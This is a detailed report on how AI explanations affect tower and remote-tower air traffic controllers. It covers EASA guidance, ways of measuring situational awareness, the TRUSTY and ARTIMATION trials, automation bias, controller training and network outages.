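Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. Three held tower ratings, but the study's example was set in a busy sector of airspace, where an AI system detected a conflict between two aircraft and proposed turning one and changing the other's height. The researchers then presented eleven reasons for wanting an explanation, in a different order for each participant.

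| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Comparing different advice for similar conflicts | 6 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the system | 4 |
| Agreeing with the system | 1, on request |

Demand was highest for paperwork, which the controllers ranked among the least important of the eleven goals. They ranked safety highest, but with only eight participants, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Two of the controllers who wanted to compare advice or learn from it said this mattered more after the work than during it.

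Distrust did not reliably increase demand for explanations either. Five of the eight saw no need for them when they doubted the system, and one reasoned that a person who distrusts the advice will also distrust the explanation. Some controllers who disagreed with the advice had already made up their minds, while others wanted to know whether the system had found something they had missed.

For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. This would keep the display clear, but a controller would press the button only if she suspected that something needed explaining. If the software wrongly classifies the runway as empty and she also thinks it is empty, she will agree with the recommendation and not press the button. Information that could reveal a shared mistake, such as a mismatch between camera and radar data, should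 therefore appear automatically.

The study records what controllers expected to want from an imagined system. It does not show which explanations would have improved their decisions.

### What fits into 51 seconds

Suppose an aircraft is 2 nautical miles from the runway, approaching at 140 knots, when a vehicle crosses the holding line. The aircraft will reach the runway in about 51 seconds (2 ÷ 140 × 3,600). The table subtracts from this the assumed time for each step needed before the aircraft can start to climb away.

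| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The system receives the picture and confirms the detection | 3 | 48 |
| The controller notices the alert | 5 | 43 |
| She finds the vehicle and checks that it is on the runway | 8 | 35 |
| She tells the pilot to go around | 5 | 30 |
| The crew responds and the aircraft starts to climb | 10 | 20 |
| Reserve for repeating a blocked radio call | 10 | 10 |

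The controller has ten seconds left for an explanation, enough to read 40 words at four words a second, but she would not be watching the runway while she read. If the aircraft is only 1 nautical mile away when the vehicle crosses, she has 26 seconds, and the steps take 31 even without the reserve, so she would have to send the aircraft around without a full check.

An explanation can also save time. If a controller needs one second to notice a box around the vehicle, and the box cuts the search from eight seconds to four, the controller saves three seconds overall. Designers should therefore measure both how long the explanation takes to read and how long the controller takes to get from the alert to the instruction, with and without the explanation.

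A sequence proposed ten minutes ahead leaves much more time for explanation. Twenty seconds spent comparing two orders is 3 per cent of ten minutes, compared with 39 per cent of 51 seconds, and the controller can choose a quiet moment. But the reason for the sequence may go out of date. If a slot first put a turboprop behind a jet, and a blocked taxiway now keeps it there, the order on the display is the same but the explanation the controller read no longer applies. The display should mark the change of reason, at least for aircraft about to move.

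After the shift, traffic no longer limits the time available for reading explanations. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted explanations attached to radar replays, with pictures of the traffic at particular moments. A replay should show what was on the display at the time, separately from anything engineers have learned since. Otherwise, a reviewer may blame the controller for ignoring information she never had. Two participants also hoped AI could write reports in a way that protected them. A report written for that purpose may leave out details that would help others avoid the same mistake.

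### One alert in three versions

For the vehicle on the runway, the display could show one of these:

- **Bare alert:** "RUNWAY OCCUPIED"
- **Evidence shown:** "RUNWAY OCCUPIED: vehicle at B2, arrival 48 s", with a box around the vehicle on the camera picture
- **Full reasoning:** "Runway occupied. Camera 7 detected an object beyond the holding line at B2 and classified it as a vehicle with a score of 0.94. Radar shows a stationary target 6 metres from that position. No runway clearance is recorded for the vehicle. The arrival is 1.9 nautical miles away at 140 knots and should reach the runway in 48 seconds. The alert limit is 60 seconds."

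The bare alert takes less than a second to read, but the controller then has to search the runway. If she has seen many false alerts, she may also assume this one is false. A bare alert suits a separate loudspeaker or light meant only to make her look up.

The version with evidence is the best of the three for live work. It identifies the object and shows her where to look and how long she has. She can confirm the alert from the camera picture, which does not depend on the software's classification. The main danger is that the box may draw her attention away from a second vehicle the software has missed. The box can also be in the wrong place, so its position should come from the camera image rather than from an estimated position on a map.

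The full version has more than 60 words and takes over 15 seconds to read, and the aircraft covers about 0.6 nautical miles in that time. The score of 0.94 could also mislead her, because it may not mean that 94 per cent of such alerts are real. An investigator would need most of these details, so the system should record them but not display them during the alert.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates operational explainability, for users such as controllers, from the explainability that developers, authorities and investigators need. Zou and Borst based their categories on EASA's roadmap, but they sort information by what it describes rather than by who needs it, as EASA does.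 The two divisions do not always match, because a controller dealing with a failure may want some engineering information.

A system that only informs the controller, at level 1A, needs no special explanations beyond existing guidance on display design. From level 1B, which includes tools that recommend a sequence, EASA asks the applicant to:

- work out which outputs need an explanation
- present each explanation clearly and unambiguously
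- include what the user needs to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate
- match the detail and timing to the task, the situation and the user's expertise
- provide further detail on request
- ensure that the explanation is valid
- tell the user when the system's operating conditions are unsafe, in time to act.

The applicant must also provide a way to record the inputs, outputs and interactions that investigators would need to reconstruct events. These are non-binding objectives in guidance that EASA is revising.

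EASA's guidance says in one passage that users in time-critical situations need concise explanations, but in another that a real-time explanation in such a situation is neither necessary nor beneficial. Judging by the runway alert, a tower system could reconcile the two by leaving out the software's reasoning and keeping the few words of evidence that speed up the check.

EASA also expects users who trust a system to accept less detail. That may be true, but a controller who trusts a tool too much is also most likely to miss its errors. If the display shows her less detail because she rarely asks for it, it may leave out the evidence that would have made her doubt a bad recommendation. The evidence needed to check an important decision should stay on the display however much she trusts the tool.

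The concept paper suggests ways to meet its objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but no way to show that an explanation is valid. A buyer can ask the supplier to rerun recorded traffic from the airport with each stated reason removed and show how often the recommendation changes. The sample should include changes of order with more than one possible cause, because a one-line explanation is most likely to give the wrong reason for these.

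## Testing whether explanations maintain situational awareness

To test whether an explanation helps controllers follow the traffic, researchers need to have them work with and without it and check what they know about the airfield. European projects have more often asked controllers whether they trusted, accepted or liked what they saw. Rerunning a recommendation without its stated reason can show that the explanation is true, but not that it helps controllers follow the traffic.

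### Measuring what the controller knows

The most direct way to measure situational awareness is to pause a simulation and question the controller. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the traffic at moments the controller cannot predict, blank her screens and ask her questions. They can cover Endsley's three levels of situational awareness by asking where a maintenance vehicle is, which aircraft it affects, and which aircraft will use the runway next. They then compare her answers with the simulator's record. Digital towers suit this method because one command can blank the panorama with the other screens. But each freeze interrupts the controller's work, and the questions test her memory of information she could check again in real work.

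Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) with en-route controllers in the 1990s. Controllers answer questions while their screens stay on and traffic keeps moving. When a signal shows that a question is waiting, the controller accepts it once she is ready. The time she takes to accept indicates how busy she is, and the time she then takes to answer indicates how easily she can access the information. For example, she probably knew the next arrival if she names it in two seconds, but probably had to search for it if she needs seven. A struggling controller may not accept the question until she has caught up, so SPAM can miss the moments when she is struggling most.

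Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies found that SAGAT picked up differences in awareness in 94 per cent of cases and SPAM in 64 per cent. She invented SAGAT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Self-ratings are cheaper. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) combines a person's ratings of how well she understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention she had to give, or supply (S):

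SA = U − (D − S)

SART partly measures workload. If a controller rates both her understanding and her supply of attention at 5 in two sessions, but the demand on her attention falls from 6 to 3, her score rises from 4 to 7 even though she reports understanding the traffic no better.

In SASHA, a method from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, an experienced controller asks the participant questions while the simulation runs, much as in SPAM. Afterwards the participant fills in a questionnaire on, for example, whether they felt ahead of the traffic or were surprised by an event. The questionnaire suits controllers' work better than SART does, but as with all self-ratings, a controller who has forgotten a vehicle may still rate her awareness highly because she doesn't know she has forgotten it. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that people's ratings of their own awareness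 often differ from their scores on objective tests.

Eye tracking records whether the controller looked at the vehicle, but she may look at it and wrongly assume that it has permission to be there. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* (2025) combines eye tracking with heart rate variability to predict awareness. Such a predictor could work without interrupting the controller, but researchers still have to train and check it against a direct measure of awareness, so it will have that measure's faults too.

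Researchers can also plant an error, such as a recommendation to clear a take-off while a vehicle is on the runway, and record whether the controller rejects it before giving the clearance. This test comes closest to measuring what an operator needs to know. However, controllers become suspicious after the first planted error, so each controller can provide only one or two useful observations.

### Choosing questions that the explanation does not answer

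An explanation can raise awareness scores by containing the answers. If the display reads "BAW412 approaching too fast" and the next question is which arrival is too fast, the controller can answer just by having read the text. Researchers should therefore score questions about the traffic in the explanation separately from questions about everything else.

The figures below are invented to show why.

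| Questions about | Correct with the recommendation only | Correct with an explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft in the explanation | 70% | 90% |
| All other traffic | 70% | 60% |

If half the questions concern the explained aircraft, the overall score rises from 70 to 75 per cent, and the explanation appears to help. If the explanation covers one aircraft in five and the questions are divided in the same proportion, the score falls to 66 per cent, although the controllers know the same things in both cases. A single average could hide the effect that worries controllers most, which is that an explanation draws attention away from the traffic it leaves out. Psychologists call this attentional or cognitive tunnelling.

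### Why trust, acceptance and workload are not enough

Controllers' trust in a tool can rise while their situational awareness falls. A controller whose tool has been right two hundred times may trust it completely and stop checking the runway. The opposite can also happen. Procter and colleagues tested a display that lowered controllers' trust in an en-route agent by exposing its weaknesses.

Acceptance is also hard to interpret because the log doesn't record why a controller accepted a sequence. She may have checked it, been too busy to check it, or thought the reason sounded plausible.

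Workload is a more plausible measure of situational awareness, because overloaded controllers tend to lose track of traffic, but low workload can also mean that a controller has stopped following it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (2019) therefore presents a system that measures vigilance through brain activity and eye tracking and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. If an explanation lowers a workload index, researchers still need to find out whether the controller understood the traffic with less effort or did less of the work.

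Measures of acceptance and workload remain useful. Controllers will switch off a tool they dislike, and a large rise in workload is a reason to reject a display whatever its effect on awareness. But these measures don't show whether controllers maintain situational awareness, so a trial needs to measure that as well.

### TRUSTY, the direct test in a remote tower

The European project TRUSTY tested explanations in a remote tower setting. Its prototype, APSARA (AI-Powered Situational Awareness for Remote Airfields), analyses camera images to detect aircraft, vehicles and hazards on runways and taxiways. According to CORDIS, it also converts radio speech into text and looks for words and patterns associated with danger.

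Software can use Word2Vec to represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. "Cross" and "hold short of" can both come before "runway 14", so they may get similar numbers despite their opposite meanings. An operator should therefore check that the software reliably separates such instructions.

APSARA also records brain activity and skin conductance to estimate the controller's workload, stress, vigilance and acceptance. The developers want to use these estimates to adjust how much explanation the display shows, but have left real-time adaptation for later research. CORDIS rates the prototype's readiness as low and describes its benefits for awareness as anticipated by the developers.

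The final trial took place in ENAC's simulator in the first two weeks of March 2025. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) reports that 17 expert controllers were each responsible for two airfields. At Toulouse-Blagnac, they handled pushbacks, taxiing and take-offs by radio. At Muret, the small airfield also used in the directional sound experiment, they supervised operations without radio contact with pilots, while the AI detected events from video and audio.

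This arrangement is sensible for testing explanations because the controller is busy with Toulouse and could easily miss an event at Muret. A few words about the event could save her from searching for it, but could also distract her from a taxiing aircraft in Toulouse. Nobody at Muret calls her on the radio, so her task is easier than in full multiple mode, where a controller serving both airports would also have to answer those calls and issue instructions.

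ENAC says the experiment was meant to explore how people interact with the AI and how transparency can foster trust, rather than to measure controllers' performance. ENAC promises results but gives none in its announcement. CORDIS's *Project Results* lists a validation report containing qualitative and quantitative analyses, and a 2026 paper for the SESAR Innovation Days by Kebir, Veyrié and colleagues, but doesn't summarise the findings of either.

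The project collected some data on situational awareness, which the Italian human-factors company Deep Blue published on 14 April 2026 in a spreadsheet, *Situational Awareness Data*. Its public record doesn't show which measure the project used or whether the figures come from the March 2025 trial. At 10 kilobytes, the file is far too small to hold raw eye-tracking recordings, so it more likely contains ratings or scores.

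These public summaries don't establish whether APSARA's explanations maintain situational awareness. An operator considering a similar display should check whether the validation report includes a comparison with the same alerts without explanations, a measure of awareness other than self-rating, and separate results for the two airfields, since controllers could maintain awareness of Muret by paying less attention to Toulouse.

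### What 17 controllers can show

Small samples are normal in this field, because controllers are scarce and their employers need them at work. In a within-person comparison, each controller works both with and without the explanation, and researchers analyse the difference between the two scores. This removes much of the variation between good and poor performers. The smallest average difference that such a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

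(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of controllers, and the result is in standard deviations of the differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, or power. For 17 controllers the formula gives 0.68, and a correction for the small sample raises it to about 0.7.

Suppose each controller answers 20 questions per display, and the differences in controllers' scores between displays have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. That is realistic, because if controllers know 70 per cent of the answers with either display, luck in which questions come up would alone produce a standard deviation of about 14 points.

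| Controllers | Smallest effect with 80% power, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 17 | 0.72 | 11 |
| 21 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 34 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 73 | 0.33 | 5 |

A trial with 17 controllers would have only about a one in four chance of producing a significant result if an explanation improved awareness scores by 5 points. The chance would be the same if the explanation reduced scores by 5 points, and missing that loss matters more to whoever has to approve the system. If a trial found an average gain of 2 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval under these assumptions would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. Reporting "no significant effect on awareness" would be correct, but it would not show that the explanation was harmless.

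Planted errors give even less information per person. Suppose 13 of 17 controllers catch the error with an explanation and 9 catch it without one. If six catch it only with the explanation and two only without, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 29 per cent of the time.

Researchers can get more data from the same controllers by asking more questions, but answers within a single freeze are often related, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would. They can also decide in advance how large a loss of awareness would be unacceptable, then test whether the results rule out a loss of that size. Several centres could run the same trial and pool their data, which is probably the only realistic way to reach 70 controllers.

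### ARTIMATION's three displays

The ARTIMATION project has published more about its results, but it dealt with resolving conflicts between aircraft in en-route airspace. It searched for new routes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. The algorithm scored candidates on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns the controller would have to order.

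Participants saw the recommendation in one of three forms. The plain display, which the researchers call the black box, showed only the recommended routes and instructions. The heat map and storyboard described earlier added explanations.

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reported a first study, which compared the displays using questionnaires and interviews with nine controllers. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reported a study with 21 participants. Its abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but its methods section and a later paper on the same project give 11 experts and 10 students. Seven of the 11 experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training.

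Each participant watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict. The recommendation then appeared for up to a minute, though participants could move on after 30 seconds. They then drew the solution they would use and answered questions. Participants saw three scenarios with each display, the first for practice.

The 2024 paper gives the following average ratings, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

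| Statement | Plain display | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
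| The tool improved my situational awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The fourth row weakens the case for explanations the most. In the hard conflicts, where participants most needed a reason, they understood the reason equally well whether or not the display gave it.

The awareness ratings barely differ, and they may come from the 2022 study. Twenty-one people giving whole-number ratings could not average 3.11 or 3.22, but nine people could produce every average in the table. If nine people gave the ratings, the gap between 3.00 and 3.22 is only two points in total, which could result from two people each rating their awareness one point higher.

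Across all 21 participants, Hurter and colleagues report that students felt a greater improvement in awareness than experts did, particularly with the heat map. They report no difference in awareness between the displays. The question also asked participants to judge the tool, and the researchers did not test what participants knew about the traffic. Students might have started with less awareness, or they might have been more willing to credit the tool.

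### The drop in measured workload

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared only the plain display and the heat map, apparently with the same 21 people. They measured workload using an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their index divides the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tends to fall:

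workload = theta (frontal) ÷ alpha (parietal)

The index was significantly lower with the heat map than with the plain display (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = .034). The drop was similar for experts and students.

Cartocci and colleagues give an effect size of 0.016, meaning the display accounted for 1.6 per cent of all the variation in the index. This share is small partly because about nine-tenths of the variation came from differences between people. Relative to the variation within people, the average drop was about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect but smaller than a study of this size can reliably detect.

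The result is also fragile because the researchers tested the effect of the explanation on four outcomes: workload, willingness to use the tool, perceived work performance and an EEG index of acceptance. If explanations had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 19 per cent of the time. A common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .0125, and neither the workload result nor the willingness result (p = .048) would meet it.

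The meaning of the drop is also unclear. Cartocci and colleagues infer that the heat map freed mental resources by making the recommendation clearer. In the Muret experiment, however, researchers read a rise in a similar index as a sign of greater engagement, so a fall could mean that participants were less engaged, perhaps because they were looking at a coloured picture instead of working out the conflict. Accuracy, speed and errors could help decide between the two readings, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded none of them. Their questionnaire also asked about situational awareness, but they report no result for it.

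### What the experts preferred

In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, saying it was simpler and let them decide faster. Of the ten students, six favoured the plain display for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

The experts' objections bear directly on situational awareness. They worried that the heat map cluttered the radar picture and covered important information, and that the storyboard took so long to study that a controller might fixate on one conflict. Some expected to need extra time to check an explained proposal. One was reluctant to accept a solution that wasn't his own, because he might be out of the loop if something went wrong. Participants also said that once they trusted such a tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them.

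These predictions deserve weight because they come from experienced people, but they are not measurements of tunnelling. The experts were used to displays like the plain one and had little training with the other two, so some of their dislike might fade with practice. In contrast to the interviews, the EEG index of acceptance was higher for the storyboard than for the plain display, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captured an immediate reaction, while the interviews captured a considered judgement about using the display at work.

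The two papers also contradict each other on acceptance. Both measure it by combining ratings of whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its display. In the 2024 paper, the plain display scores significantly higher than the heat map (p = .033), but in the later paper, the heat map scores significantly higher (p = .048). The later paper doesn't explain the reversal, so its claim that explanations make controllers more willing to use AI is weakly supported.

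Some participants thought explanations would be more useful in planning, and that the tool would help most with conflicts between three or more aircraft. But they also found the heat map and storyboard least useful in complex situations, where they wanted an answer rather than an explanation.

### TAPAS and MAHALO

TAPAS tested explanations on two en-route tasks, traffic flow management and conflict resolution. In flow management, planners balance demand and capacity in advance, and an error does not immediately endanger anyone. CORDIS reports that controllers spent a week working with the prototypes at different levels of automation and traffic, including in difficult conditions. The project's representative, Cordero, called user acceptance impressive.

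Varying the traffic was a good idea, because an explanation that helps in a quiet sector may distract in a busy one. But the outcome CORDIS highlights is acceptance, and a controller can welcome a clear table of predicted distances and still miss an aircraft that isn't in it.

The MAHALO project examined whether designers should make automation solve problems as the controller would, which the project called conformance, or make the automation's own method easier to understand. The team varied the two separately in simulations of en-route conflicts, making it possible to tell whether a controller accepted explained advice more often because she understood the explanation or because the advice matched what she was going to do anyway. Many studies of explanations cannot distinguish these reasons.

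Tests of situational awareness are informative when the software proposes something the controller would not have chosen. When the advice matches her own plan, she already knows the reasons for it, so her answers to questions about the plan are weak evidence of whether the display helped. A tower trial could use each controller's own sequences from an earlier session to construct both kinds of recommendation.

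### Evidence from other kinds of work

Researchers have measured awareness more often in studies of people supervising robots, drones and industrial systems. In 2022, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, generally without adding workload, although awareness did not improve in every experiment that measured it.

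Two simulations with uncrewed vehicles illustrate how much an explanation's effect depends on the information it adds to the display. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues had 30 people choose between two plans for a group of vehicles. An automated assistant recommended one plan, sometimes wrongly. Participants made better choices when the display added the assistant's reasoning, and they improved further when it also showed uncertainty. They were better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not rise.

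In the same year, Wright and colleagues tested an assistant that proposed route changes for a convoy and was right 66 per cent of the time. Participants also had to watch for threats and answer messages. Those who saw the assistant's reasoning performed better and showed less automation bias than those who saw only its suggestions. But a third group, who saw even more detail about the reasoning, performed worse and showed more automation bias.

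The convoy task is the closer match to a tower because the traffic, the messages and the explanation all competed for attention. But the participants were ordinary people rather than controllers, and the assistant was wrong a third of the time. No operator would install a sequencing tool that unreliable, and people check a tool less when it is nearly always right.

### Whether explanations make wrong advice more convincing

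An explanation can help a controller catch an error, but it can also make the error look justified. Both effects have appeared in experiments outside aviation.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model reached its figure were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. A tower controller busy reading which inputs affected a landing time might similarly overlook that the runway is occupied.

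Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI if they make its answers easy to check. Their participants solved mazes with AI help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to verify, people followed fewer wrong answers than they did without an explanation. This supports using explanations that point to evidence, such as a box around a vehicle, rather than ones that describe a calculation the controller cannot repeat.

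In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants rated the most effective ones least favourably. A tower controller could decide on a sequence before seeing the AI's answer when planning ten minutes ahead, but not when she has 51 seconds to act on an alert.

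Trials should therefore count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right, and that adding explanations changes controllers' responses as follows.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 760 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 30 |
| All recommendations accepted | 780 | 885 |
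| Correct responses, including rejected errors | 790 | 875 |

Acceptance rises and so does the number of correct responses, so both figures suggest success. Yet controllers act on 50 per cent more wrong recommendations. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the consequences. An unnecessary rejection may cost a minute of runway time, while a wrong take-off order may cause a go-around or worse. (These numbers are illustrative.)

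The published ARTIMATION results do not separate responses to right and wrong advice in this way, and ISA's evaluators left testing with planted errors to future simulations. How explanations affect controllers when the advice is wrong is therefore still mostly inferred from studies that used students, online participants and maze tasks.

### From en-route control to the tower

En-route and tower controllers both have to follow several moving aircraft while software makes recommendations. It is therefore reasonable to expect that an explanation will compete for a tower controller's attention too, and that experienced controllers will prefer a display they can read at a glance. However, the size of the effects measured in en-route control may not be the same in towers.

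Time is the most obvious difference. ARTIMATION's participants had 30 to 60 seconds with each recommendation. An en-route controller with eight minutes to resolve a conflict can spend a minute studying a heat map, but a tower controller with an aircraft two miles out doesn't have that long. Cartocci and colleagues likewise consider their results most relevant to en-route control, and suggest simpler cues for busy towers, such as colour-coded alerts.

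ARTIMATION also removed the main drawback of reading an explanation, which is that it takes a controller's attention away from live traffic. Participants watched the traffic, then studied the recommendation, then drew their answer. Because they did not have to control traffic while they read, the experiment could show that a heat map was hard to understand, but not that it caused a controller to miss a vehicle. Missed traffic is the main risk in a tower, so even a clearly favourable result would transfer poorly to real operations.

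An en-route controller follows labelled symbols on the same radar display that shows the software's highlights, but a tower controller also has to find things that carry no label, such as an animal on the runway or a vehicle without a transponder. An explanation built from tracked aircraft will tend to direct the tower controller's attention to traffic the system has already detected. In multiple mode, it may also keep the controller's attention on one airport while something happens at the other.

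A useful tower trial would use moving traffic and compare three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and the same recommendation with an explanation. Without the first condition, researchers could not tell whether the explanation improved awareness or only restored some of the awareness lost through automation. They would freeze the simulation shortly after an explanation appeared, when attentional tunnelling is most likely, and ask mainly about traffic that the explanation did not mention. For a remote tower centre, at least some questions should concern the airport the controller was not looking at. Near the end of the trial, each controller would receive one wrong recommendation with a plausible explanation.

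## Training controllers and preparing for failures in service

Controllers who move from a conventional tower to a digital one already know how to handle traffic, but they must learn to do it with different equipment. They also need to know what to do when that equipment fails, which a course built around normal traffic may not teach.

### Converting to the new desk

The Remote Tower Center Lower Saxony in Braunschweig, Germany, provides air traffic control for the city's airport and a flight information service for Emden airfield. In 2024 DLR replicated the centre's desks in its simulator and ran a conversion course with the operator, DFS Aviation Services. Metz, Hagl and Jakobi (2026), in *From Tower to Center*, followed eight Braunschweig controllers and five Emden flight information officers through the course.

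The course began with theory and some time to try out the desk, including a mouse with 20 functions that controls all the displays. Each person then handled traffic in four 45-minute runs, two on each of two days, and took a one-hour exam after the last run. The runs and exam totalled four hours of simulated traffic. Braunschweig's traffic rose from five flights in the first run to 17 in the third, while Emden's rose from six in the first run to 16 in the exam.

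All 13 passed. The table compares the first run with the exam. Participants rated their own awareness and trust from 0 to 6.

| Measure | Braunschweig controllers | Emden officers |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 4.4 to 5.0 | 4.3 to 5.5 |
| Trust in the system | 3.0 to 3.5 | 4.8 to 5.3 |
| Average taxi time | 253 to 248 s | 188 to 163 s |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The same people took part in both runs, but Metz and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, so they may have missed a real improvement. They also had no runs from a conventional tower, so the results can't show whether controllers worked as well at the new desk as at the old one.

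The fourth run was the hardest. Average taxi times at Braunschweig rose to 307 seconds, and trust fell in both groups. Metz and colleagues attribute the longer taxi times mainly to the parking stands and runway direction in that scenario. They link the extra radio time to aircraft flying circuits, which need more instructions than a simple arrival or departure. Circuits probably deserve extra practice, both because of these added instructions and because the main display shows only 180 degrees at once, so an aircraft flying around the airport can leave the display.

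The Emden officers trusted the system more than the controllers did, perhaps because all five had come straight from the academy and had never worked with a direct view of an airfield. As centres recruit more people without that experience, fewer staff will notice what the screens don't show.

Shadow-mode trials with live traffic can show how well the real cameras work in haze or a low sun, which a simulator can't. CANSO also describes a "hot" form of these trials, in which controllers handle the traffic from the digital tower while the existing tower stands by to take over. Controllers can also help much earlier. In an interview published by SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, the German provider DFS credits part of its first remote tower's success to controllers and technicians who joined the project at the start. The controllers wrote their own requirements for the tender.

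At Bodø, flight information officers preparing for multiple mode learn to scan their screens in a fixed pattern. In *Utvikling av senter for fjernstyrte tårn for lufttrafikktjenester*, Duestad (2025), the centre's head of operations, describes a circular pattern and a T-shaped one, and says the centre doesn't yet have enough experience to prefer either. Officers also learn a standard screen layout, so that a colleague who comes to help can find everything quickly. They may swap the positions of two airports on the screens only when little is happening, because they need time to get used to a new scanning pattern. Duestad says complacency and boredom threaten situational awareness, since even an officer with several airports will have long periods without traffic.

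### Training for AI support

The Lower Saxony course, as Metz and colleagues describe it, included no practice with equipment failures or wrong advice. A centre that adds AI support has to train controllers to handle both.

Controllers first need to know where the tool is weak, in more detail than a general warning that it may make mistakes. If they know, for example, that landing predictions run about 15 seconds late in a strong tailwind, they can judge when to leave a bigger gap. Engineers can identify such weaknesses from the airport's own records, and they need to revise the warnings whenever the software changes.

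Controllers need practice in rejecting bad advice, because live work provides very little. Suppose a sequencing tool is wrong once in 500 recommendations and a controller sees 40 in a shift. She will meet a wrong one about every twelve shifts, and most of those will cause only a minute's delay. In a simulator, she can practise on several dangerous ones in an afternoon.

There is some evidence that planting errors in training helps. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. Participants who saw the aid fail a few times during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. They weren't controllers, and there is more time to check a diagnosis than a take-off. Too many planted errors could also teach controllers to distrust a tool that is nearly always right, so instructors should tell them how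 often it fails in service.

Controllers also need regular work without the tool. The out-of-the-loop experiments described earlier suggest that watching software sequence aircraft is a poor substitute for doing it. An operator could switch off sequencing recommendations for one live session a week, in moderate traffic, and have controllers practise for the busiest hours in the simulator. Controllers should practise without runway incursion alerts only in the simulator, because switching them off in live traffic removes a protection.

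### What the record of outages can tell an operator

Public accounts of remote towers' reliability come largely from the organisations that run them. The operator at Örnsköldsvik reported no issues in the five years since introducing the system (Lidman, 2020, *Swedish airport operator insists remote tower technology is safe*). It isn't clear whether this means there were no outages or only that none affected flights.

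DFS says its controllers in Leipzig safely handled more than 15,000 flights at Saarbrücken, 450 kilometres away, over twelve months. International Airport Review's *More than one year of remote control at Saarbrücken* (2020) equates this to over 11,000 hours of remote operation. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the figure must count several desks or a longer period. Even if nothing had failed in 11,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as one failure in about 3,700 hours.

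Conventional towers also depend on computers. In 2019 a fault in the tower systems at Gatwick stopped all flights for about two hours and led to 26 diversions and an estimated 95 cancellations, according to AVweb's *Gatwick Flights Suspended For ATC Systems Failure (Updated)*. Norway closed its northern airspace for around 90 minutes when a technical error shut down radar systems at the Bodø control centre, which handles en-route traffic. NewsInEnglish.no's *‘Technical error’ halted air traffic* reports that aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations while most others stayed on the ground.

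An outage in the north-eastern United States in September 2026 is most directly relevant to remote towers because they depend on long network links. A critical circuit in Philadelphia failed, and controllers tried to switch to a back-up that relied on a fibre-optic line. Construction contractors in New Jersey had cut that line, according to Boston 25 News' *Flying out of Logan Airport today?* (2026), and five airports had to hold their traffic.

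Two links can be less safe than they look if the same event can cut both. If each is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. But if both cables share a trench, and a digger cuts them once in ten years and repairs take eight hours, that adds an average of 48 minutes a year. Buyers should ask for a map of both routes and regularly run live traffic over the back-up link to check that it works.

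### When all the video goes

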